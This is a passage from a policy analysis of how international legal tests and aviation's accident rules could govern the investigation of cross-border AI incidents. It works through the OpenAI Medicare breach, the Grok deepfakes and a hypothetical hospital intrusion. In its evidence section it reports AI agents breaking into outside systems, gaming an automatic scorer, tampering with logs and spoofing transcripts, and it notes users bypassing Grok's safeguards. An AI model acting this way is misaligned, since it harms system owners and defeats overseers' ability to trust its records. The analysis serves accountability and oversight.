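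The Philippines made such a request in November 2021, over killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". The judges let the prosecutor resume the investigation in January 2023, and the appeals chamber upheld that decision three to two in July. Venezuela asked in April 2022 for the deferral of an investigation into alleged crimes against humanity by its security forces and their supporters. *JusticeInfo's ICC rejects Venezuela appeal against protest probe* quotes the judges' finding that Venezuela had taken only "limited investigative steps". Venezuela lost its appeal in March 2024.

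The judges could not apply the same-person test because there were no suspects yet. They asked instead whether Venezuela was investigating the same categories of people, meaning senior members of the security forces and pro-government individuals. The Diplomat Magazine's *ICC Appeals Chamber confirms the decision authorising the resumption of the investigation* notes that a state seeking a deferral must provide the information to support it, as the court had already held in the Philippine case.

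This early version of the test would suit AI incidents better than the Kenyan version would. A reviewer could ask whether the national authorities were examining decisions at the right level of the company. If the evidence suggested that executives had removed a safeguard to save time, an inquiry into only the engineer who started the training run would be inadequate.

Deferral is slow. The Human Rights Centre records that the prosecutor put the Venezuelan investigation on hold after the April 2022 request and did not get permission to resume until June 2023, 14 months later. During a deferral, Article 18 allows the prosecutor to ask for permission to preserve important evidence that might otherwise disappear. An AI body would need that power from the first day, since a developer might routinely delete the relevant logs within weeks.

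Even when no state has acted, the ICC can turn down a case because it is not serious enough. In 2010, ten people died as a result of an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza. The ICC's prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that soldiers had committed war crimes, but declined to open an investigation because the potential cases were not grave enough. She kept to that decision even after judges asked her to reconsider. A similar rule would prevent an international AI reviewer from examining most near misses, unless its founding treaty counted potential as well as actual harm.

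### Exceptions to exhausting local remedies

Complementarity depends on what a state has done about a case, whereas the local remedies rule considers what the injured person could have obtained from the state's courts and tribunals.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, listed the exceptions in Article 15 of its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. Diplomatic protection is the practice by which a state takes up the claim of an injured citizen or company against another state. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often use them as a guide to customary law. Nobody has to exhaust local remedies if:

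- no reasonably available remedy offers a reasonable possibility of effective redress
- the state alleged to be responsible has unduly delayed the process
- the injured person had no relevant connection with that state at the date of the injury
- the person is manifestly unable to use the remedies, for example because the state will not let them in
- the state has waived the rule

The wording about effective redress is a compromise. An older test excused claimants only if a remedy was obviously futile, which is hard to prove, while a looser one would have excused anyone whose chances looked poor.

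A remedy must also be something the person can claim as a right. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applied this test in 2007 in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom Congo had expelled. Congo argued that he should have asked its prime minister to reconsider, but the court held that asking for a favour was not a legal remedy. Much of what AI regulators can do about an incident is similarly discretionary, so a victim probably would not have to petition the regulator before turning to an international body. But a victim who has a right to sue the developer for damages might well have to do that first.

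The exception for people with no relevant connection could matter a great deal for AI. Local remedies are usually required because somebody who moves to a country, invests there or does business there accepts its courts. People who merely live downwind of a foreign factory have not accepted the courts of the country where it operates. The Commission had in mind cases such as cross-border pollution and the Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. These precedents are not entirely clear, because such accidents often injure the neighbouring state as well as its citizens.

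If an American company's agent broke into an Australian hospital group's server, the group might therefore be able to skip the American courts, as long as it had no relevant dealings with the United States. A hospital that had bought the same company's software would have a weaker argument for skipping them. Either way, Australia would separately have to show that the United States was legally responsible for something.

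A treaty can remove the need to show that a national process is inadequate. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state can claim compensation without anyone first going to the launching state's courts. An AI treaty could include the same rule for incidents that cross borders, which would spare victims years of litigation in the developer's home country.

The burden of proof is more evenly divided under the local remedies rule than at the ICC. In Diallo's case, the International Court of Justice required the claimant state to prove that Diallo had exhausted local remedies or that an exception applied. The other state then had to identify an effective remedy that he had not used.

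### The European standard for an effective investigation

The European Convention on Human Rights protects life and prohibits torture. The European Court of Human Rights has concluded that governments must therefore investigate suspicious deaths and serious ill-treatment. A bad investigation can breach the Convention even if the state had no part in the death. The authorities must act on their own initiative once they know about the matter, and the court assesses their investigation against four main criteria:

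- **Independence.** The investigators must be independent of the people they are investigating, in practice as well as on paper.
- **Adequacy.** The investigation must be capable of establishing what happened and identifying those responsible, which includes securing the evidence.
- **Promptness.** The authorities must start quickly and keep going at a reasonable pace.
- **Openness.** The public must be able to scrutinise the process to some extent, and the victim's family must be able to take part as far as they need to in order to protect their interests.

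In *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the court applied these criteria to the death of Pearse Jordan, an unarmed man whom a police officer shot in Belfast in 1992. The officers investigating the shooting were not independent of those involved. Prosecutors did not explain why they brought no charges, the family could not see witness statements before the inquest, and the inquest was still unfinished more than eight years after the shooting. The court held that the United Kingdom had breached the Convention, but it did not decide whether the shooting itself was lawful.

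The European Court of Human Rights examines what an investigation left out, but it does not require the authorities to secure a conviction or even to solve the case. In 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby houses and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and gave them suspended fines worth about €10. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European judges objected that the trial had never properly addressed the officials' responsibility for the deaths. The case also established that the state's duties to protect life extend to dangerous industrial activities, which could plausibly include running some AI systems.

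The court has also dealt with companies that hold the evidence. In 1999, somebody posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. The internet provider refused to identify the person, and Finnish law gave the police and courts no power to compel it. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse a failed AI investigation on the grounds that its own law did not let it demand the developer's logs.

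*Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019) comes closest to the problem of home and affected states. In 2005, gunmen killed three members of a Turkish Cypriot family in the part of Cyprus that the Cypriot government controls, and the suspects fled to the Turkish-controlled north. Each side investigated, but they did not cooperate, and nobody stood trial. The judges held that when the evidence or suspects are in another country, both states may have to cooperate, one by asking for help and the other by giving it. They found that Cyprus had done enough by requesting extradition, but that Turkey had breached the Convention by returning the requests without a reply.

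An affected state needs almost exactly this duty from a developer's home state. However, the Convention binds only 46 European countries, and neither the United States nor China can join. Its strictest standards apply only to deaths and serious ill-treatment, so an intrusion that injured nobody would create a much weaker duty, if any.

### How the tests compare

| | ICC complementarity | Exhaustion of local remedies | Effective investigation |
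|---|---|---|---|
| What opens the way to review | No state is genuinely dealing with the same case | The injured person has tried the state's remedies, or an exception applies | A victim or relative complains of a poor investigation, normally after trying national remedies |
| Who has to prove what | The state must prove that it is investigating | The claimant must prove exhaustion or an exception; the state must identify any unused remedy | The complainant needs an arguable case; the state must account for what it did |
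| Deference to the state | Little if it is inactive, a lot once it takes real steps | It gets the first chance to put things right, unless its remedies are hopeless | It can choose the form of the investigation, but the court examines the details |
| Process or outcome | Process, and above all whether the state intends to bring the person to justice | Whether the remedy could produce effective redress | Process; the investigation need not succeed |

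All three tests allow a state to reach an outcome that others dislike. This would help persuade governments to accept fallback review, because a regulator that investigated properly and decided not to punish a developer would usually avoid international review.

The ICC's test is the easiest to apply when a state has done nothing, but it is lenient towards a state that investigates badly without meaning to protect anyone. The European criteria are better at detecting this failure. Independence would be particularly useful for AI, since regulators often rely on the developer's own account of what went wrong.

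The ICC's definition of inability describes a state whose institutions have broken down, and even the broad reading in Gaddafi's case concerned a government that could not exercise its powers on its own territory. The definition would not clearly cover an affected state that could not get a foreign developer's logs, so an AI treaty would have to specify that lack of access to evidence abroad counts as inability.

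### Sham proceedings and weak states

Critics object that complementarity rewards governments for appearing to act. Sudan created a special court for crimes in Darfur in June 2005, the day after the ICC's prosecutor opened an investigation there. The court tried only a few cases, mostly against low-ranking defendants, and did not try any of the people most responsible. A home state could similarly announce a taskforce on an AI incident as soon as an international body showed interest.

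The ICC's case law offers a partial test for whether a national process is inadequate. Sudan's court did not stop the ICC from issuing arrest warrants, because it was not prosecuting the same people for the same conduct. Kenya submitted 29 documents, but they did not stop the ICC from proceeding either. Interviews, forensic reports and decisions about named suspects are hard to fake. But the judges see only what the state and the other parties give them, and a government that carried out every step with no intention of finding anything would be much harder to detect.

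Supporters of the rule also think that the prospect of an international case can produce real proceedings. In *Proactive Complementarity (Revisited)*, the law professor William Burke-White argues that the threat of prosecution is the ICC's most powerful tool for getting states to act, because most governments do not want an international court to displace their own courts. He gives Kosovo and Congo as examples where outside pressure led to new courts or trials. His third example, Sudan, is weaker because it shows only that the government became more willing to consider trying the former president, Omar al-Bashir, as his transfer to the ICC came closer.

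Other critics think the court trusts national authorities too little. *Absolutist Admissibility at the ICC* argues that the court has replaced shared authority with a presumption of competition, and puts the prosecutor's preferences above the good-faith reasoning of national officials. The requirement that a national case should "sufficiently mirror" the ICC's is clearly open to this criticism. It comes from the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Libya* (2014), which upheld the decision on Gaddafi. Judge Anita Ušacka dissented, and would have defined the relevant conduct much more broadly. Under the requirement, a state with sensible reasons to investigate different suspects or events can lose its case because it did not anticipate what the prosecutor would choose.

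An international body reviewing AI incidents could reduce this problem by telling the national authorities at the start which questions it expected them to answer, and letting them decide how.

The tests are also harder for weak states to pass. A poor country may investigate honestly but fail to prove it because it can't document every step and hire lawyers to present the record, as a rich country can. Every full investigation that the ICC opened before 2016 concerned an African country, which damaged the court's reputation in Africa. But the court was not simply targeting weak states, since several of the governments, including those of Uganda and Congo, had asked it to act.

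The main response has been *positive complementarity*, which means helping states to investigate and prosecute crimes themselves. The International Law Association's *Complementarity in International Criminal Law* (2022) traces the idea to the ICC's first years. Experts advising the new court recommended a "partnership" with national authorities in 2003, and the prosecutor adopted a policy of encouraging national proceedings soon afterwards. The Rome Statute does not use the term, but Article 93(10) provides its clearest legal basis. It lets the ICC share evidence with a state that requests it and has already started investigating serious crimes, even if that state has not joined the court. If another state helped the ICC to obtain a document, that state must agree before the court shares it.

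Burke-White would go further and make such help a routine part of the prosecutor's work. He considers expertise the easiest help to provide, through training or by lending staff to national teams. Sharing evidence is riskier, so he would do so only after a government had taken concrete steps towards a genuine prosecution and signed an agreement on how to use and protect the evidence. He does not think the court should give governments money.

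After an AI incident, the affected states most in need of help would be those with a damaged system and nobody who can interpret what an agent did to it. An international body could send them technical investigators without accusing anyone of failure, and governments might accept that long before they accepted a review. Article 93(10) would be too restrictive a model, because a country might need the investigators just to start an investigation.

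The International Law Association also warns against choosing a remedy before studying the obstacle. It gives the example of a country that gets help writing new criminal laws when it already has adequate ones that it never uses. Similarly, technical help would do little if a home state has the skills and legal powers to investigate its developers but chooses not to.

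## The tests applied to three AI incidents

A reviewer could turn these legal tests into five questions about how a country handled an AI incident. The questions below are illustrative and do not come from any treaty or official proposal. They combine the ICC's rule on inactive states with the European criteria for an effective investigation, and add a question about evidence held abroad.

| Question | If yes | If no |
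|---|---|---|
| 1. Has a national authority opened an inquiry? | Go to question 2 | Review, after a short period of notice |
| 2. Does the inquiry cover the developer's conduct as well as the damaged system? | Go to question 3 | Deference, with a deadline for widening the inquiry |
| 3. Are the investigators independent of the developer and of officials with a stake in the result? | Go to question 4 | Deference, with a deadline for bringing in outsiders; review if interested parties control the result |
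| 4. Is the inquiry moving fast enough? | Go to question 5 | Deference, with a deadline |
| 5. Can the investigators obtain the evidence and understand it? | Deference | Deference, with a deadline and an offer of technical help; review if the evidence stays out of reach |

Deference means the international body does not review the incident. If the national authorities missed a deadline, the body would review only the part they had left undone. It would put the questions to the home state and the affected state separately, and an adequate inquiry in either country would prevent an international review. As at the ICC, a government would have to document what its investigators had done.

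Applying the tests in this order saves effort, because anyone can usually find out within days whether an inquiry exists, while judging whether investigators understood a developer's logs may take a team of engineers.

Two of the three cases below are real. The third is hypothetical, because when a government closes an inquiry in secret, outsiders seldom have enough information to study it.

### The Medicare breach

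Australia easily passes on the first question, since it had a taskforce, a rapid review and a parliamentary inquiry. The second is harder, because PM&C's terms of reference for the rapid review concentrated on the government's own arrangements rather than on why OpenAI's controls had failed.

The parliamentary committee came closer. According to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Jason Kwon of OpenAI appeared before it with representatives of Anthropic and described new internal measures against rogue agents. But a company's description of its new measures does not establish what went wrong. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent testing failures at frontier developers came from faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Finding out whether that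 was true of the Medicare agent would require examining how OpenAI had set up the run.

A criminal investigation could do that. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the government was already considering whether OpenAI could face charges. The reviewers later recommended options for a new "failure to prevent" offence, which suggests they doubted whether the existing offences fitted.

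Australia does poorly on independence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate among the agencies that carried out the review with PM&C. Both had handled OpenAI's warning before it reached the prime minister's office, so they were helping to assess their own work. The government also published the recommendations at first without the report behind them. But the parliamentary committee is a second check that the agencies do not control, so a reviewer would probably ask only for an outsider to confirm the findings.

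The dates in Information Age's timeline allow a fairly exact answer on speed. All of them are in Australian time.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Breach to email | 19 June to 10 September | 83 |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 |
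| Announcement to published recommendations | 24 September to 10 November | 47 |

A count of 84 days from the breach to the email uses the American date for the breach, 18 June, but the Australian date for the email.

If OpenAI had been under a 15-day deadline like California's, starting when it became aware of the breach, its report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, and the email would have been at least 14 days late. The documents show only that the security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so OpenAI may have known earlier. If the 15 days had started at the breach itself, the report would have been due on 4 July and the email would have been 68 days late. The 54-day difference is the time OpenAI took, at most, to find the incident.

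No such deadline applied. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after incidents like this. The Australian review recommends only that officials consider time-bound reporting, and it sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The government itself acted quickly once it knew. It went from an unread email to published recommendations in 61 days, and few public inquiries are that fast.

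The last question concerns evidence. Services Australia's staff could investigate their own server but not OpenAI's systems, and PM&C's reviewers accepted that Australia "will rely on constructive cooperation" from developers. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating, Australia could not have finished its investigation, even though it was willing to.

It is unclear whether any American authority has looked into the breach. An international body could ask the US government what it had done and treat a reply without documents as inaction, so it would not have to find out for itself.

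Even so, Australia's work would probably keep the body out for now. The body should defer to Australia but set a deadline for the parliamentary committee or the police to explain why OpenAI's controls failed. It would step in if the company withheld its logs and the American authorities declined to get them.

### The Grok deepfakes

At least ten authorities in nine jurisdictions took some action on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

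On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that made it easier to edit other people's pictures on X, the social network run by its sister company X Corp. Users soon found harmless-sounding words that got past the safeguards, and used them to undress real people in pictures. The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, of about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The companies said they learned of the problem on 28 December. They restricted the public X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on 8 January and the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

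Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok outright, India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, as Just Security recounts. These were attempts to stop the harm. Six other authorities opened or widened investigations:

| Authority | First steps in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Contacted X on 5 January; opened a case on 12 January | Open; narrowed on 14 October |
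| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation on 14 January; sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | No later step listed by April |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Opened a case on 15 January | Found violations on 11 June; "not resolved" |
| European Commission | Opened a case on 26 January | Open on 3 December |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator | Opened cases on 3 February | No known outcome |
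| Paris prosecutors | Widened an existing inquiry; searched X's offices in February | US Justice Department refused to help in April |

Canada got furthest, in 147 days. Its commissioner found that both companies had broken privacy law. His staff examined the developer's conduct closely and learned that xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an older image model, but did not add its replacement, released in July 2025, to the assessment until March 2026.

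The Canadian investigators worked from public sources and the companies' written answers, which had large gaps. X Corp. reported removing 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users. It also said its fixes had cut violations by about half, but did not make clear what the original total was. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images for the standalone version of Grok.

The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that it was safe. They refused, and he could not force them to comply because Canadian law gives him no power to issue orders, as he acknowledged when announcing the result (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). However, the companies agreed to send quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fixed the problem.

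Ofcom has far greater powers, including fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but a narrower remit. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone version of Grok, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. It could pursue X for spreading the images but not xAI for building the tool that made them. The ICO (2026) partly filled the gap by investigating both companies' use of personal data.

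Ofcom also planned to collect evidence independently of the companies. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test Grok on X from Ofcom's own accounts and devices. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had issued no provisional finding on the images by mid-October, when it dropped the child-protection part of the case to speed up the rest.

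In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. On 3 December, she was still waiting for the Commission's decision.

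Taken together, these efforts are arguably adequate, although Just Security calls the response a failure. Between them, the authorities are examining the developer, the platform, the use of personal data and possible crimes. The companies imposed their first restrictions three days after Ofcom contacted X, so public and official pressure may have worked faster than any international body could have.

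The weakness is that nobody is responsible for what the inquiries leave out. Each regulator mostly sees its own country's users, and Canada's 126 posts are weak evidence about three million images. xAI could also do the minimum in each place, and Just Security reports that it blocked sexualised deepfakes only where they were illegal.

One important question seems especially likely to go unanswered: who decided to release the editing feature with such weak safeguards, and what did they know? Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Written answers from the company's lawyers are unlikely to settle whether managers had heard warnings from that team.

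A fallback reviewer should therefore list the main questions and check that at least one authority with access to the evidence is pursuing each of them, rather than count the inquiries. California is the best placed to find out about decisions inside xAI, because it can use American courts. Its attorney general acted early, sending xAI a cease and desist letter in January 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), but Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* lists no later step. The reviewer could give California a deadline to show that it had interviewed staff or obtained internal messages. If California had done neither, the reviewer could examine xAI's internal decisions itself and leave the other questions to the regulators already working on them.

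### An inquiry closed for national security

Suppose an agent built in country A gets into a hospital network in country B. It disables the scheduling system for two days, and two patients die because of the delay. A's regulator opens an inquiry within a week, seizes the developer's logs and interviews its engineers. Four months later, it announces in one sentence that it has closed the inquiry on national security grounds. A's armed forces use the same model as the agent. The regulator publishes nothing else and gives B no explanation.

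In some ways, this inquiry is better than any response to the Medicare breach or the Grok scandal. It started quickly, and the investigators had both the evidence and the skill to interpret it. But outsiders cannot answer the second and third questions, because they cannot tell whether the investigators examined the developer's conduct thoroughly or the defence ministry told them to leave a valuable supplier alone.

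The secrecy could be honest, since explaining how the agent got in might help somebody repeat the attack or reveal what the armed forces do with the model. If B had to prove that A was shielding the developer, it would almost certainly lose, because A holds all the documents. A would have to disclose something about its inquiry if the burden were on A to prove that the inquiry was genuine.

Human rights judges have faced this problem before. In 2004, Macedonian agents held Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, in a hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which had mistaken him for a terrorism suspect. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2012 that Macedonia had not investigated his complaint effectively. The judges also said that governments had often used claims of state secrecy to obstruct the search for the truth.

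A fallback body could give A a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, to provide a confidential account of the inquiry. The account would need to cover what the investigators examined, who decided to close the case, and whether anyone outside the defence establishment agreed. B would also need to know at once whether the flaw that let the agent into its hospital was still open. If A's account was convincing, the body could say so publicly without publishing the reasons.

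Much of what B wants to know may not be secret. Investigators can often explain how an agent escaped its developer's controls without describing what an army uses the model for. If a state refused to explain the escape separately, even in confidence, it would have failed to show that its inquiry was independent, and the body should open a review.

### When most states are unable

The fifth question creates a difficulty because few governments can investigate a frontier developer well. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in their country's protection against AI risks. These include having no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. If Britain counts as unable to investigate despite its well-regarded AI Security Institute, so do most of the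 24 countries in the readiness assessment. A body meant as a last resort would then become the first investigator almost everywhere.

That would also give governments a bad incentive. A government that wanted to avoid a dispute with a powerful company could keep its regulator short of staff and powers, then pass each awkward case to the international body.

A narrower definition would help: a state should count as unable only if it has tried and failed to get specific evidence or expertise for a specific incident. The body would offer engineers first, since a lack of skill is easier to fix than a lack of legal power. Under that definition, Australia was able to investigate the Medicare breach as long as OpenAI cooperated, and would have become unable once it asked for a log and could not get it.

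### Protection without a sham inquiry

The ICC's idea of shielding mainly concerns sham proceedings, but the French case shows that a home state can protect a company without holding any proceedings. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over suspected abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent data extraction when they added the Grok images to the case. They summoned Musk to answer questions in April. The US Justice Department refused to help in a letter dated 17 April, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

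The US Justice Department rejected several French requests, including some to compel interviews with Musk and X executives. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) reports that the department called the investigation a politically motivated attempt to regulate an American company in breach of the First Amendment. Musk welcomed the news, Fortune (2026) reported, and he stayed away from Paris. Lawfare contrasts this with the case of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024 after he flew into the country.

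The American objection may be sincere. Part of the French inquiry concerns how a social network ranks posts, and American lawyers of many political views would worry about a foreign prosecutor policing that. The objection is much weaker for sexual images of children, which are illegal in both countries. The department refused the requests together, so it also protected the company on this stronger part of the French case.

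The European court's ruling on Cyprus and Turkey would be hard to apply to this refusal, if it applied at all. Turkey lost because it returned extradition requests without a reply, whereas the United States gave reasons. A fallback treaty could borrow a stricter rule from extradition law, under which a state that will not hand over a suspect must consider prosecuting that person itself. For AI incidents, a home state that refused to share evidence would have to investigate the same questions and report the result. Under that rule, the United States could still have refused France's request on free-speech grounds, but it would have had to investigate the images of children itself.

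The affected state can also come under pressure. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. If the Commission dropped the Grok case for that reason, the result would not be independent of X and xAI, even though the investigators were. The third question should therefore cover foreign governments with a stake in the case as well as domestic officials.

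### Deadlines and fairness

AI developers replace their models quickly. xAI replaced Grok's December 2024 image model after about seven months, so a two-year inquiry may end after the developer has replaced the model in question several times. But an accused company needs time to see the evidence and reply. Ofcom told the public in February that such investigations typically take months, and that a decision needs a fair process if it is to stand.

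Australia's rapid review took 47 days, partly because the reviewers were mostly examining their own government and did not have to prove a case against OpenAI. Some investigations take much longer. The European Commission opened a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024 and took about 32 months to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now inspect the file and respond before any final decision.

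Separate deadlines for each stage would work better than a single one, which would come either too late to protect anyone or too soon to be fair. Air accident investigators already use separate deadlines. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. For an AI incident, the authorities could have to preserve the logs within days, confirm within 15 days that they were investigating, and publish what they knew about the cause after three months. They would have a year from opening the case to reach at least provisional findings, with extensions if they gave reasons. Canada would have met the one-year deadline with seven months to spare. For the Commission's Grok inquiry, that deadline would fall on 26 January 2027.

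## How an international reviewer would get its evidence

To work out why an AI agent broke into a server, a reviewer needs records from both the victim and the developer. The victim's logs can show what the agent did to the server, but the reasons are usually in the developer's records, which the victim cannot inspect.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of what the agent wrote and did | The developer, or an outside tester or customer who ran the agent | Routine deletion, or tampering by the agent |
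| The exact version of the model | The developer | Retraining or retirement |
| The agent's instructions, permissions and network settings | Whoever launched the agent | Later changes overwrite them |
| Monitoring alerts and the response to them | The developer | Routine deletion |
| Internal messages and risk assessments | The developer | Automatic deletion, especially when staff leave |
| Staff recollections | Current and former employees | Fading memory, legal advice, non-disclosure agreements |
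| Logs of the damaged system | The victim | Short storage periods, or repairs that overwrite them |

The victim's logs may be the first evidence to be lost, because many organisations keep them for only 30 or 90 days. Services Australia confirmed the Medicare vulnerability 88 days after the breach. With a 90-day limit, its staff would have had two days left to copy the earliest entries. With a 30-day limit, those entries would have expired more than three weeks before OpenAI's security team wrote up the breach.

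After the Hugging Face breach, METR set out the access that an independent investigator would need. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the investigator should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

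Running the model is important because a transcript records only what an agent did once. An investigator with access to the model can repeat the situation with one instruction changed and see whether the behaviour stops. METR would ideally also test what happens when a developer removes parts of the training data, which an outside team could hardly do without the developer's computers.

A reviewer would also need to check transcripts against other records. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, was one of three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to get an automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and that some tried to tamper with logs. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging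 Face incident*, a summary on the Italian website noze, 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed.

Even an honest developer may not know what its records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering evidence requested by METR, an outside organization. In them, staff found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

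A government body sometimes has the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. A reviewer could have started with the institute's copies of the transcripts and compared the institute's account with Anthropic's.

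From the first day, a fallback body would need the power to preserve evidence. That power should cover a copy of the model as well as the logs. Storing a model costs almost nothing compared with training it.

### Who leads an air accident investigation

Aviation has the most developed rules on sharing evidence between the country where something went wrong and the country whose company built the machine. These rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, published the current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, in 2024.

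The state where an accident happens, which Annex 13 calls the State of Occurrence, must investigate it through an authority independent of the aviation regulator. It can delegate some or all of the investigation to another state or a regional investigation body if both sides agree. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture can each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and join the discussions about causes. A state whose citizens died or were seriously injured has weaker rights. It can send an expert to visit the scene and follow the investigation's progress, and it receives the final report.

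This allows a country to investigate a product it could not have built. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Ethiopia led the investigation and sent the flight recorders to France because it lacked the equipment to read them. American investigators took part and later published comments disputing parts of the final report.

Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and an American representative would have taken part, with OpenAI engineers as advisers. Australia might also have heard sooner. Under Annex 13, if the State of Occurrence does not know about a serious incident, the state of registry or operator must notify it without waiting for missing information. OpenAI waited 29 days, partly to gather more facts. But Annex 13 binds governments, so the rule would have helped only if the American authorities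 had known about the breach.

Annex 13 also treats near misses more seriously than most AI laws do. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, differing from an accident "only in the result". The State of Occurrence must investigate both accidents and serious incidents for any aircraft over 2,250 kg.

### The 30-day rule

Annex 13 contains a working fallback rule for accidents and for serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kg. Paragraph 5.1.3 works as follows:

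1. The State of Occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation.
2. Another state asks it in writing to delegate. The state of registry has the first claim, then the states of the operator, design and manufacture, in that order.
3. If the State of Occurrence agrees, or does not reply within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate "with such information as is available".

The rule's best feature is that a failure to reply counts as permission. As under the ICC's rule on inactive states, nobody has to prove bad faith or a lack of skill. The state that wants an investigation only has to show that it sent its letter and that the deadline for a reply has passed.

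Paragraph 5.1.3 provides no next step, however, if the State of Occurrence refuses the request within 30 days, so a government can block the procedure simply by refusing. It can also avoid the procedure by opening an investigation and doing it badly, because the rule applies only when there is no investigation at all.

The state that takes over may have little evidence to work with because, according to a note to paragraph 5.1.3, the rule does not necessarily give it access to the accident site, the wreckage or other evidence in the State of Occurrence. The rule is also a Recommendation, which ICAO regards as desirable, rather than a Standard, which governments must follow unless they notify ICAO that their practice differs.

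A country can make the rule stricter. South Africa's regulations under the *Civil Aviation Act, 2009* (2009) require its chief investigator to make the request if the State of Occurrence decides not to investigate and South Africa is one of the four eligible states. If that state consents or does not reply within 30 days, the investigator must open an investigation. South African officials therefore cannot drop a case to avoid offending another government, although they still have no right to evidence abroad.

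A second 30-day rule covers unpublished findings. The investigating state should publish its final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. If it publishes neither within a reasonable time, any other state taking part may ask the investigating state for permission to release a statement on the safety issues, and should release it if it gets no reply within 30 days. In the hypothetical hospital case, this would let country B warn other hospitals about the flaw, but only if A had allowed B to take part in the inquiry and did not refuse the request.

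For AI, the request in paragraph 5.1.3 would need to go in the opposite direction. After a crash, much of the evidence is in the State of Occurrence, and the fallback investigator is a state with links to the aircraft. After an AI incident, the home state has the evidence, and the affected state is more likely to want an inquiry. An AI treaty could let the affected state or the international body send the request to the home state. If Australia had written to Washington on 15 September, when it confirmed the vulnerability, the 30-day period would have ended on 15 October.

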